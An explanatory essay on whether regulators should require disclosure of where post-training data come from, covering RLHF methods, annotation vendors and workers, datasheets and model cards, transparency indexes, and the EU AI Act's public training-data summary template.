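# Should regulators require disclosure of where fine-tuning and preference data come from?

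## Where fine-tuning and preference data come from

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn in two broad stages. The first and far larger stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in trillions of words of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, which covers everything after that, the developer trains the model further on much smaller sets of example answers, ratings and comparisons, which strongly affect how it talks and what it refuses. The provenance of these examples is the record of which people or other models made them, how the developer obtained them and on what terms. Developers mostly keep this record to themselves. The European Union and California now require published summaries of training data, but how much the law should require developers to disclose about the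 provenance of post-training data is a narrower and less settled question.

Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, which has only been pre-trained, completes it with George W. Bush, then continues like a badly scraped web page, with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling deadline and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) post-trained from that base model, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

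Developers use three methods to turn the rambling model into the concise one. Fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, which it learns to reproduce. Preference training teaches it which of two answers people like better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives it problems, such as mathematics or coding tasks, whose answers a program can check, and strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Checkable problems need less human judgement, but someone still has to come up with them.

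### One comparison, from prompt to changed behaviour

Few developers have documented how they collect human comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, gives one of the fuller accounts, releasing both a preference dataset and the method used to create it.

Wang and colleagues drew real users' prompts from WildChat and ShareGPT, two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT, and had two models from a pool of 17 answer each one. Three to five annotators then compared the two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, scientific and coding prompts, and Translated supplied those for prompts in languages other than English. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took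 part, and the rules barred them from using language models to help.

Suppose four annotators compare two answers to a coding question and give ratings of +2, +2, +3 and −1. The team keeps the three closest ratings, +2, +2 and +3, and rounds their average to +2, which means the second answer is better. If those three ratings had differed by more than two points, the team would have discarded the comparison. The final dataset contains 40,476 comparisons.

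A reward model turns these verdicts into something a computer can apply to answers no annotator has seen. It is itself a language model, altered so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and an answer. The usual way to train one borrows the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

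$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the annotators preferred A, and a half-trained reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, which the formula converts to a probability of about 0.82 that A wins. Training minimises a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.18 and the penalty 1.70, so training would adjust the scores much more strongly. Wang and colleagues use a variant that also weights the penalty by the strength of the rating. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 0.82, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Lambert points out that the preferred answer may well be wrong, as long as the other one was worse.

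The last step is reinforcement learning. The model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Wang and colleagues applied this step to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already been through post-training. Its score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

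That score was with a reward model trained on the English comparisons. With one trained on the multilingual comparisons, the score reached only 69.8. Length also affected the English reward model more. When both answers were concise, it picked the better one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% when the worse answer was long-winded. The multilingual model's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.3%.

Differences like these are hard to attribute to one cause. Scale AI's annotators gave more strong verdicts than Translated's, who hedged more. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their annotators differently, but the multilingual prompts were also older and perhaps easier. Written instructions seem to have mattered too. Coding annotators had to consider comments and tidy style, and a reward model trained only on the coding comparisons scored 54.8%, barely above chance, on a coding test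 where only correctness counts. Without knowing about the vendors, prompts or instructions, an outsider could not have suspected any of these causes.

### Who and what supplies the data

OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) lists the sources of the company's human feedback as "AI trainers, red teamers, employees, and users", which groups several quite different supply chains in one line. Red teamers are people who attack a model to find its faults.

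Employees are the simplest case. The developer already knows who they are, and provenance means only which team wrote or rated the examples and under what written policy.

Developers buy human data in bulk from vendors. According to Lambert, a smaller preference data contract costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries and a detailed instruction document that the buyer and vendor agree on beforehand. The default terms often forbid the buyer from releasing the data. Provenance here means the vendor's name, the annotators' countries and qualifications, the instructions, the contract, and the annotators' pay and working conditions. The vendor probably holds much of this information, and the developer would have to ask for it.

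Vendors increasingly sell professional expertise. AI companies have spent billions of dollars on people who can write down what makes a financial analysis or advertising copy good, since no program can check it. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site ifeng, follows an out-of-work content writer it calls Katya. At the vendor Mercor, Katya joined several hundred people writing prompts, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for a buyer whom managers called only "the client". A second job was to grade chatbot conversations with real users, many of them apparently Malaysians and Vietnamese practising English. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work for it each week, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been customers. A worker in this position cannot tell whose model the work went into, and the users presumably don't know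 that a stranger read their conversations.

One vendor may also serve many competing developers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that frontier laboratories and ordinary enterprises draw on the same network of experts. The Information reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company wants Chinese model developers among its clients. If rivals use the same vendor, its name is unlikely to be worth much as a trade secret, though the instructions and criteria that each developer writes for it may be very valuable.

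Users also supply data when they click a thumbs up or down, choose between two answers, or chat. OpenAI uses data from users whose settings allow it and excludes business customers' data. The provenance of a user's rating is mainly a matter of consent, which depends on the product, the setting, and what notice the user had at the time.

Open datasets have sources of their own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released every stage and data point of a family of Ai2 models, so readers can trace where the data came from. One set of web-search examples takes its questions from published benchmarks and from prompts that users had consented to release. OpenAI's GPT-5 filtered the questions, and an agent running on GPT-5 carried out the searches that Olmo 3 was then trained on. Describing this set only as "open data" on a disclosure form would be accurate but would omit most of its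 history.

Other models contribute to this data in two ways. In distillation, a developer trains on another model's answers. In AI feedback, a model does the annotators' job, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, a widely used open preference set. It is useful to record which model and version was used, what prompt or criteria it was given, and whether its owner's terms allowed the use. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms can limit commercial use of GPT-4's ratings, and that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers. As a precaution, they replaced ChatGPT's side of the conversations they borrowed with text from other models.

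Lambert judges that synthetic answers have largely replaced human-written ones in fine-tuning data, while frontier laboratories "still treat human preference data as a competitive moat". Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows the proportion of human to AI judgements used in the latest models, so disclosing even one accurate percentage would add to what is publicly known.

### Why size is a poor guide

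A fine-tuning dataset of 300,000 examples, each 500 tokens long, contains 150 million tokens, or 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token pre-training corpus. Actual proportions are now often higher because developers generate millions of long synthetic answers. Olmo 3 used 45 billion tokens in post-training, about 0.8% of the 5.93 trillion it used in pre-training, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). A second open model used 37.5 billion tokens in post-training, about 0.3% of its 11.2 trillion pre-training tokens.

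The size of a dataset is a poor guide to its effect on a model. When Ettinger and colleagues added WildChat conversations to a basic fine-tuning mix, the score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, rose from 5.8 to 19.2, while MMLU, a test of knowledge, rose only from 50.0 to 51.9. In their 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, the preference stage alone raised AlpacaEval from 42.2 to 69.7 and MMLU from 79.0 to 81.9. The released preference set has 259,922 pairs, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), compared with 2,152,112 fine-tuning examples. Sizes vary even more within the fine-tuning mix. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a breakdown with 302,406 examples from WildChat and 69 in a set labelled "Hardcoded", presumably answers that the developers wanted nearly word for word.

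Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds beyond a model's manner of responding. The paper *LIMA* proposes the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and ability from pre-training, and that a small set of examples then teaches it the right format. Lambert grants that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but he thinks the hypothesis is wrong overall because post-training now also builds abilities such as long chains of reasoning. Models also learn to refuse requests at this stage. Lambert names safety as an early and popular use of preference training, which made models harmless as well as helpful. A rule that required developers to disclose only their largest data sources would miss much of the data behind these changes.

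### What "disclosure" could mean

People who call for disclosure may have different ideas about what the developer should hand over, who should receive it, and what the recipient should do with it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possibilities by what the developer has to produce.

- Level 1a, dataset information: size, types of source, processing, and whether the data include synthetic, personal or copyrighted material.
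- Level 1b, supply chain information: how and from whom the developer collected the data, consent, licences, vendors, contracts, and who the data workers were and how the developer compensated them.
- Level 2a, membership access: a yes or no to the query whether a given document is in the training data.
- Level 2b, subset access: samples, or part of the data, or the prompts that generated them.
- Level 2c, full access to the data for one or more stages of training.

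They then identify the least disclosure that would serve each purpose and ask how anyone could check it.

| Purpose | Minimum level | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Know whether the data include personal information | 1a and 1b | Regulator inspects the data, or relies on complaints |
| Find out whether one's own name or likeness is in them | 2a | Users can probe the model but cannot rule inclusion out |
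| Judge how representative the data are | 2b or 2c | None listed |
| Protect copyright | 2a | Requires the actual training data |
| Comply with licensing law | 1b | Difficult; complaints from data owners |
| Respect other developers' terms of use | 1b | Those developers can watermark their outputs |
| Keep test questions out of training | 1a | Model behaviour may expose large omissions |
| Choose products made with fair pay | 1b | Consumers cannot check at present |
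| Rule out forced or child labour | 1b | Complaints to a regulator |

For post-training data, most of the information of interest is at level 1b, but testing the finished model reveals almost nothing about it. Questioning a chatbot won't show what an annotator earned, for example. This level also has the least legal coverage. Shen and colleagues cite an existing legal requirement for most items at level 1, but none for vendors, contracts or data workers. Instructions to annotators have no obvious place in the scheme; the nearest entry is the generating prompts at level 2b. For readers mainly concerned with how the model behaves, Shen and colleagues caution that developers can correct for skewed data during training, so a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

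The levels do not specify who receives the information, and the burden on the developer depends heavily on who does. A business customer might only need an assurance that the model it builds on was not trained on a rival's outputs in breach of contract. An auditor could read the annotators' instructions and a random sample of comparisons under a duty of confidence, and a regulator could demand the contracts. Publishing the same material would give it to every competitor.

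The case for requiring disclosure is that people would learn things they cannot discover by testing a finished model, and that developers who must name their sources will choose them more carefully. The case against is that the same information gives developers a competitive advantage, that outsiders can rarely verify it, and that those who receive it may be unable to act on it. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, call the trade-off between transparency and opacity inherent, but how severe it is depends on the evidence. Have investigators traced faults in released models to post-training data, and would disclosure have helped them do so sooner? Do the documents that developers already publish or file mention vendors, annotators or other models' outputs? How much trade secrecy is preserved if only a regulator or an auditor sees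 the information? Did companies in other industries change their purchasing when the law made them disclose their suppliers?

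## Datasheets and model cards

Researchers created standard forms for recording where data came from well before chatbots made that information commercially sensitive. In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which describe the people who labelled the text in a language dataset as well as those who wrote or spoke it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. EU lawmakers later included datasheets in the technical documentation for high-risk AI systems.

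*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a short document to accompany each trained model, mainly to show whether the model works equally well for different groups of people. Its two sample cards describe a smiling-face detector and a toxic-comment detector. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists nine sections from the proposal, and only one is about training data, so a reader who wants to know who produced the data, and on what terms, needs the datasheet.

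### Questions that reach feedback data

Gebru and colleagues group their questions by stage, from the reasons for creating a dataset to its maintenance. Several apply directly to preference data:

- Who created the dataset, on whose behalf, and who paid for it?
- Who collected the data (students, crowdworkers or contractors, for example), and how much did they earn?
- What procedures did they use, and how did anyone validate them?
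- Did an ethics board or similar body review the work, and what did it conclude?
- Did the people in the data receive notice and give consent, and what was the exact wording?
- Can those people withdraw their consent later?

Gebru and colleagues worded the datasheet questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They want dataset creators to read every question before collecting any data, so that creators might change their plans if they can't answer one well. They also warn that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains.

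"Datasheets for Datasets" gives two worked examples, a collection of face photographs and a set of film reviews. In both, the people who assemble the data are easy to tell apart from the people the data describe. This is harder with preference data. A contractor who ranks two answers is paid to collect data, but the ranking also records the contractor's own judgement, and the prompt may have come from a user who never met the contractor or the developer. The questions about consent therefore apply to at least two groups, contractors and users.

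### A datasheet for InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 and a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a good test case for the form. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's contractors in unusual detail.

| Question | What Ouyang and colleagues report | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Who created the data, and why? | OpenAI's alignment team, to make GPT-3 follow users' instructions | |
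| How large is the dataset? | 12,725 training prompts with example answers; 33,207 with rankings of answers | The exact number of ranked pairs |
| Who wrote the prompts? | Contractors wrote 89% of the first set; customers wrote 80% of the second | Who the customers were |
| Who wrote and ranked the answers? | About 40 contractors from Scale AI and Upwork, a freelance marketplace | How many came from each, and how much each person contributed |
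| How did OpenAI choose them? | Tests of spotting sensitive content, ranking answers as the researchers did, and answering sensitive prompts, plus a self-assessment | How many candidates failed |
| Who were they? | Mostly from the US or Southeast Asia, 75% under 35, according to a voluntary survey with 19 replies | The contractors who did not reply |
| What did they earn? | Survey respondents thought the pay was fair | Any rate of pay |
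| What were their instructions? | Helpfulness came first during training; excerpts from the instructions for the final evaluation | The training instructions themselves |
| How often did they agree? | 72.6% of the time | Any measure of disagreement on most comparisons, which only one person labelled |
| Did anyone review the ethics? | No mention in the appendix on contractors | Whether a review took place |
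| Did users know? | A recurring notice told customers on OpenAI's test page that the company could train on their data | The exact wording, and any way to withdraw |

Some gaps are minor, such as the missing total number of comparison pairs. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, so the total must be between about 200,000 and 1.2 million.

The missing instructions matter more. Contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but the order changed for the final evaluation, and Ouyang and colleagues publish only the evaluation instructions. They explain the difference, but someone who read only the published instructions would misunderstand what the model learned from. They also suspect that InstructGPT hedges too much partly because they told contractors to reward epistemic humility, so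 even a single line of instructions may affect how the finished model behaves.

Knowing who the contractors were may matter less, at least within one workforce. Ouyang and colleagues split theirs into five groups, trained reward models on the preferences of four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. A separate set of contractors, who had not been screened, preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original contractors did. But everyone in both tests came through the same two suppliers, so the results don't show what would have happened with other groups, such as nurses in Nigeria or retired teachers in France.

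OpenAI had already shown that it could fill some of these gaps. *WebGPT* (2021), its paper on a model that answers questions by searching the web, gives each supplier's share of the data. Ten contractors from Upwork provided about 25%, and 46 from Surge AI provided about 75%. OpenAI paid them by the hour instead of by the task. Five of the 56 contractors produced around half of the data, which the headcount alone would not show.

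Documentation for a preference dataset needs to answer some questions that Gebru and colleagues do not ask directly, such as which version of the instructions applied to which comparisons, how evenly the work was spread among annotators, and whether another model supplied any of the judgements. General forms tend to miss such details. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026), a review of 59 academic works on dataset documentation tools, finds that tool creators tend to offer overly general tools that reflect their own needs.

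### What developers publish about newer models

OpenAI did not keep publishing as much detail as it did in the InstructGPT paper. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose the values and data behind their models, finds no further information about annotators for GPT-4 and later work.

Developers now publish model cards, technical documentation or longer "system cards" with major releases, but their descriptions of the data mostly list types of source. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes two examples. Mistral's documentation for Mistral 3 Large lists public information from the internet, datasets licensed from third parties, synthetic data it generated itself, and "user generated input and output from Mistral AI products such as Le Chat". Google's statement lists public datasets, data from crawlers, commercially licensed data, and user data, including "user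 interactions with the model", subject to its terms of service and users' privacy controls.

OpenAI's statement under California law is similar. In Orr's summary (*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, 2026), it lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Anthropic has been more direct about withholding information. When researchers assessed its Claude 4 models in 2025, the company described the answers to 27 of their 100 questions as "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property".

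These statements contain some useful facts. A Le Chat user can learn that Mistral trains on conversations, and a reader of OpenAI's statement can learn that people labelled some of the data. But the statements would leave almost every row of the InstructGPT table blank. "Human-labelled" could describe 40 contractors or 40,000, and "synthetic" could mean answers from the developer's own model or from a competitor's. A list of this kind also doesn't separate pre-training data from post-training data.

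### Measuring the gaps

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models and datasets, when fewer than half of the models there had one. Developers rarely completed the sections on limitations and environmental impact. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found that by September 2026, 66.4% of about three million models and 71.1% of about one million datasets had cards, but it checked only that the file existed. It also cites a study by Kapitsaki of 11,682 cards for popular datasets, only 3.47% of which described the source data. Most of the growth in cards could therefore have added little to what people know about provenance.

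*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures disclosure by the largest developers in more detail. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each item that a company disclosed adequately about its flagship foundation model, a large model that other people can adapt to many uses. The researchers asked 23 companies for reports. Seven sent one, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or publish more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

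Twelve indicators cover how developers acquire data, and several of them apply to post-training. Companies earn points for naming their five largest sources of new human-generated data, publishing the instructions given to the people who produced it, and explaining how they pay data workers, where those workers live and what protections they have. They also earn points for disclosing the sources and purpose of synthetic data and how users learn that the company trains on their data. A developer that lacks information can usually earn the point by naming the vendor that holds it or by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure.

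The average overall score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average for data acquisition was 31%, and three companies account for most of it. IBM met all 12 indicators, AI21 Labs met 11 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, met seven. The other ten companies averaged fewer than two. Google and Meta met four each, Anthropic three and OpenAI one, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI met none. Disclosure was a little better for distillation, which a separate indicator covers. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed which other models their flagship depended on.

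The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the drop in 2025 exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones and made several others stricter. They also scored a different set of companies. Their direct comparisons between 2024 and 2025 are better evidence. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta stopped disclosing its instructions for creating data. The number of companies willing to prepare a report fell from 14 to seven.

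### Is voluntary documentation enough?

There is a reasonable case for leaving disclosure to developers. IBM's score shows that a company can publish all of this and still sell models. The three most transparent companies all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build on a model and so have reason to ask what went into it. Persuasion can also work. In 2024, when the predecessors of Wan and colleagues first asked companies for reports, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Much of it concerned data work, including statements from several companies that they used no human labour to create training data. Good documentation may also attract users, since *What's documented in AI?* found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads.

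a16z's *AI Model Facts*, from a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, adds that mandates fall hardest on small companies. When a mistake in a disclosure carries a penalty, someone has to check every statement, and a large company can spare more lawyers for this. AI21 Labs and Writer are both start-ups, and they came third and second in the index, so collecting the information is evidently not beyond a smaller firm. But an index does not fine anyone for an error, and a16z's worry is about fines. Its argument supports lighter duties or penalties for small developers more than it supports having no duty at all.

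Voluntary disclosure works least well for the developers with the most users. Wan and colleagues suggest that consumers have less direct use for information about data than business customers do, which gives companies less reason to publish it. Copyright lawsuits also make it risky to be specific about sources. IBM estimated that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost a total of about $10 million, so its secrets are probably worth much less than a frontier laboratory's. A company can also stop disclosing at any time, as Meta did with its instructions. Data workers are in an even weaker position than consumers, because they are not customers of the company whose model they help to train.

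Some of the reasons developers give for secrecy also apply to only part of the information. Google told Wan and colleagues that disclosing its training data and how it acquires them could help attackers poison the data by planting harmful examples where the company will collect them. That is a real concern for a list of websites, and perhaps for the name of a vendor whose workforce an attacker could join, but publishing an hourly wage seems unlikely to help anyone poison a dataset.

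A legal duty would not automatically produce better answers. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than four million cards on Hugging Face, along with discussions and records of changes, and found just over 1,500 genuine references to the EU AI Act. The cards that mentioned the Act mostly covered who was responsible for complying and included little on how to comply. The search ended a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, so it was too early to judge the effect of enforcement. The results do suggest that developers will write little about a requirement unless it specifies what they must write.

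### Missing reasons

Orr, who studies how people make datasets, would find datasheets inadequate even if every developer filled them in honestly. Orr argues that dataset creation is iterative and ad hoc, and that documentation later turns it into a "clean, linear narrative". Readers may learn what went into a dataset but not why, and they cannot see where the developer might have chosen differently. In an earlier interview study, Orr (2024) described datasets as reflecting their creators' personal judgements and trade-offs within the limits of their institutions.

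Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to answer a datasheet's questions while they worked, and opposed automating the answers because that would remove the need to think. An account written afterwards can also give reasons for decisions that a critic could dispute. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they kept their team of labellers small so that they could communicate closely with it, and that they used one labeller for most comparisons to save money. They also stopped asking contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because contractors had to guess too much about how people would use the answer.

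Orr's objection applies more strongly to the instructions given to contractors. Ouyang and colleagues say these changed during the project as the team gave feedback, corrected confusing passages and worked out what it wanted to measure. They do not publish each version or show which comparisons contractors made under it. The final paper's single dataset may therefore combine several, each based on a somewhat different idea of a good answer.

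*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* offers one remedy, a framework that draws on software engineering to open each stage of a dataset's development to scrutiny. For preference data, this could be as simple as keeping dated copies of the annotators' instructions, with a sentence on why each version replaced the last. This would take little extra work, since the developer has to write the instructions anyway. Publishing the record would be a much greater burden because the instructions are valuable to competitors.

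## The European Union's public summary of training content

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the data used to train them. A provider is the company or body that develops a widely capable model or places it on the market. The summary is separate from the confidential technical file that regulators can request. The requirement also applies to open-source models, although the Act exempts them from some other paperwork.

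Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", using a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. According to Recital 107, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, enforce their rights under EU law. It should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and should respect trade secrets. A provider can list its main datasets and describe the rest in a narrative.

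The European Commission published the template on 24 July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers must cover every stage "from pre-training to post-training, including model alignment and fine-tuning", which clearly includes fine-tuning and preference data. The summary need not cover documents that a model only retrieves while answering, unless the model is also trained on them.

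Providers have had to publish the summary since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. The summary is due by the day a model goes on the EU market. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, and they may leave gaps where information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as they state and justify those gaps. A provider that keeps training a model must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change it materially. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and demand corrections, but it will not check whether a model was trained on any particular work. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI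 model providers* (2025) notes that the template is mandatory, unlike the code of practice that the EU published in the same month.

### Most fine-tuners are exempt

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version. It must then name the original model and report only the data it added, so its summary could be entirely about post-training. Very few companies will have to write such a summary, because under the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model normally counts as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

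Fine-tuning rarely comes close to that. For a given model, the compute needed for ordinary training grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, so Olmo 3 is a fair guide. Its post-training used about 0.8% as many tokens as its pre-training, so a company that started from the pre-trained model would have to repeat all of Ai2's post-training more than 40 times to reach a third. Reinforcement learning uses more compute per token because the model has to write many answers before it can learn from them, but even if all of the post-training used ten times as much compute per token, the total would be only about 8% of the compute used for pre-training.

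The threshold therefore covers companies that in effect resume pre-training, and exempts almost everyone who adapts a model with examples or ratings. Many models on Hugging Face are presumably adaptations of other models, and very few of them can have needed this much computing.

Requiring a summary from every hobbyist or hospital that adapts a model would make little sense, but computing power doesn't measure how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. The original provider also doesn't have to report data that others add later. If a company fine-tunes an open model on a few thousand examples and sells it to millions of people, nobody has to publish anything about those examples.

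### Filling in the template

Suppose an imaginary provider, Larkfield, releases a chat model pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets and then post-trained on five kinds of data. The table shows where each kind belongs and a minimal answer the template seems to allow.

| What Larkfield used | Section | A minimal answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ready-made comparisons of medical answers, which a vendor bought from nurses in Kenya | 2.2.2, private datasets from third parties | Yes. Text. Comparisons of answers to medical questions, in English. |
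| Thumbs up and down from its chatbot's users | 2.4, user data | Yes. Text, from our chatbot. |
| Answers and grades from a competitor's model | 2.5, synthetic data | Yes. Text. The competitor's model, with a link to its summary if there is one. |
| Example answers that contractors wrote to order | 2.6, other sources | Yes. People wrote example answers for us. |
| An open preference dataset of 260,000 pairs | 2.1, publicly available datasets | Other public datasets include comparisons of chatbot answers, in English. |

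Larkfield doesn't have to name the open dataset because it is too small. Providers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type (text, images, audio or video) that they used. For Larkfield's text, 3% is 300 billion tokens. At 2,000 tokens a pair, the preference dataset has 520 million tokens, so it would have to be nearly 600 times as large to reach the threshold. The 3% rule works well for identifying the main datasets used in pre-training, but it will leave almost every open preference dataset unnamed.

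The summary can also omit another model's influence. Section 2.5 explicitly covers distillation and AI feedback, and requires providers to name any general-purpose model they used that is on the market. But synthetic data from a public dataset belong in section 2.1 instead. A provider that trained on UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4, could therefore describe it as a public dataset containing synthetic data, without naming UltraFeedback or GPT-4.

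Much of the data that vendors supply fits two sections of the template. Section 2.2.2 covers private datasets from third parties. The provider must describe their content and languages, but has to name a dataset only if its use is already public knowledge. Section 2.6 requires only a narrative description, and its examples include "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" and human data for reinforcement learning. Under the template, providers report each dataset once, in the most relevant section, so two companies with the same supplier may describe its data in different places.

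The template has no field for the vendor's name or the workers' countries, pay or instructions. The closest is a field for regional or demographic characteristics of the training data as a whole, which providers fill in only when the information is relevant and readily available. Quantities are just as hard to recover, because providers give one overall size for each type of data. For text, they choose between less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so Larkfield would tick the same box whether it had used a thousand human ratings or ten million.

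### Trade secrets and a fuller alternative

The Commission says these limits balance people's rights against the protection of providers' secrets. It requires specific details only where someone needs them to exercise a right under EU law, and it wants to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". Providers therefore don't have to disclose the mix of sources. They give few details about licensed data because the copyright owners who signed the licences already know about the licences. They have to say more about public datasets, which are not secret.

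The argument about licences is reasonable for a publisher that sold its archive, but a data worker, such as a Mercor contractor who knows the buyer only as "the client", has not signed the contract between the vendor and the developer. The Commission's list of legitimate interests covers copyright, data protection, consumer rights, non-discrimination, cultural diversity, research and fair competition, but not working conditions. A field for workers' pay would therefore fail the Commission's test even if pay were not a trade secret.

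Some of the listed interests would justify more detail about human feedback. The Commission wants companies that build on a model to be able to judge the diversity of its data, and the diversity of preference data depends partly on who the annotators were. A list of annotators' countries would help these companies and reveal little about how to train a model. Publishing the instructions given to annotators is harder to justify, because they are valuable to competitors and Recital 107 rules out technical detail.

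Before the Commission wrote its template, the digital rights group Open Future and the non-profit Mozilla published a more detailed one. In the accompanying policy brief, Open Future (2024) argued that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information when there are legitimate reasons to publish it. In Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, a company researcher who advised on the proposal describes it and interprets the Act as requiring consideration for trade secrets but not absolute deference.

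Hugging Face's proposal sorts data by source and by use. Sources include a separate category for data bought from data workers, and uses include pre-training, fine-tuning, evaluation and safety. Hugging Face argues that a single format for all these cases would obscure the information that matters most in each. The Commission's template adopted only the distinction by source, so readers of a summary generally can't tell whether a private dataset supplied text for pre-training or ratings for the reward model.

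A summary can give more detail without becoming much longer. For web data, the researcher recommends listing the most common sites. The open dataset FineWeb covers 4 million web domains, but the top 100 account for 5% of its pages and the top 10,000 for 28%. A provider could likewise name its five largest suppliers of human data, a disclosure that already earns credit in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. This would still expose commercial relationships, but not what each supplier produced or how the provider used it.

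### The first summaries

For most of the first year, the largest developers published no summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for them in January 2026, starting with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none from those six. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required.

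The search found four summaries from smaller organisations and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Blankvoort and colleagues scored all five on 242 metrics, each of which tests one piece of information. For example, the provider's name and its contact details are separate metrics. An evaluator gave each metric 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted it by importance, and a second person checked the result. The scores combine into two percentages. One is for transparency, which means that the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The other is for usefulness, which means that people can find, understand and act on the information.

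Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Polish model Bielik and a model from the image company Bria AI all scored above 80% for transparency. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. Microsoft answered the template's question about whether it used public datasets by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

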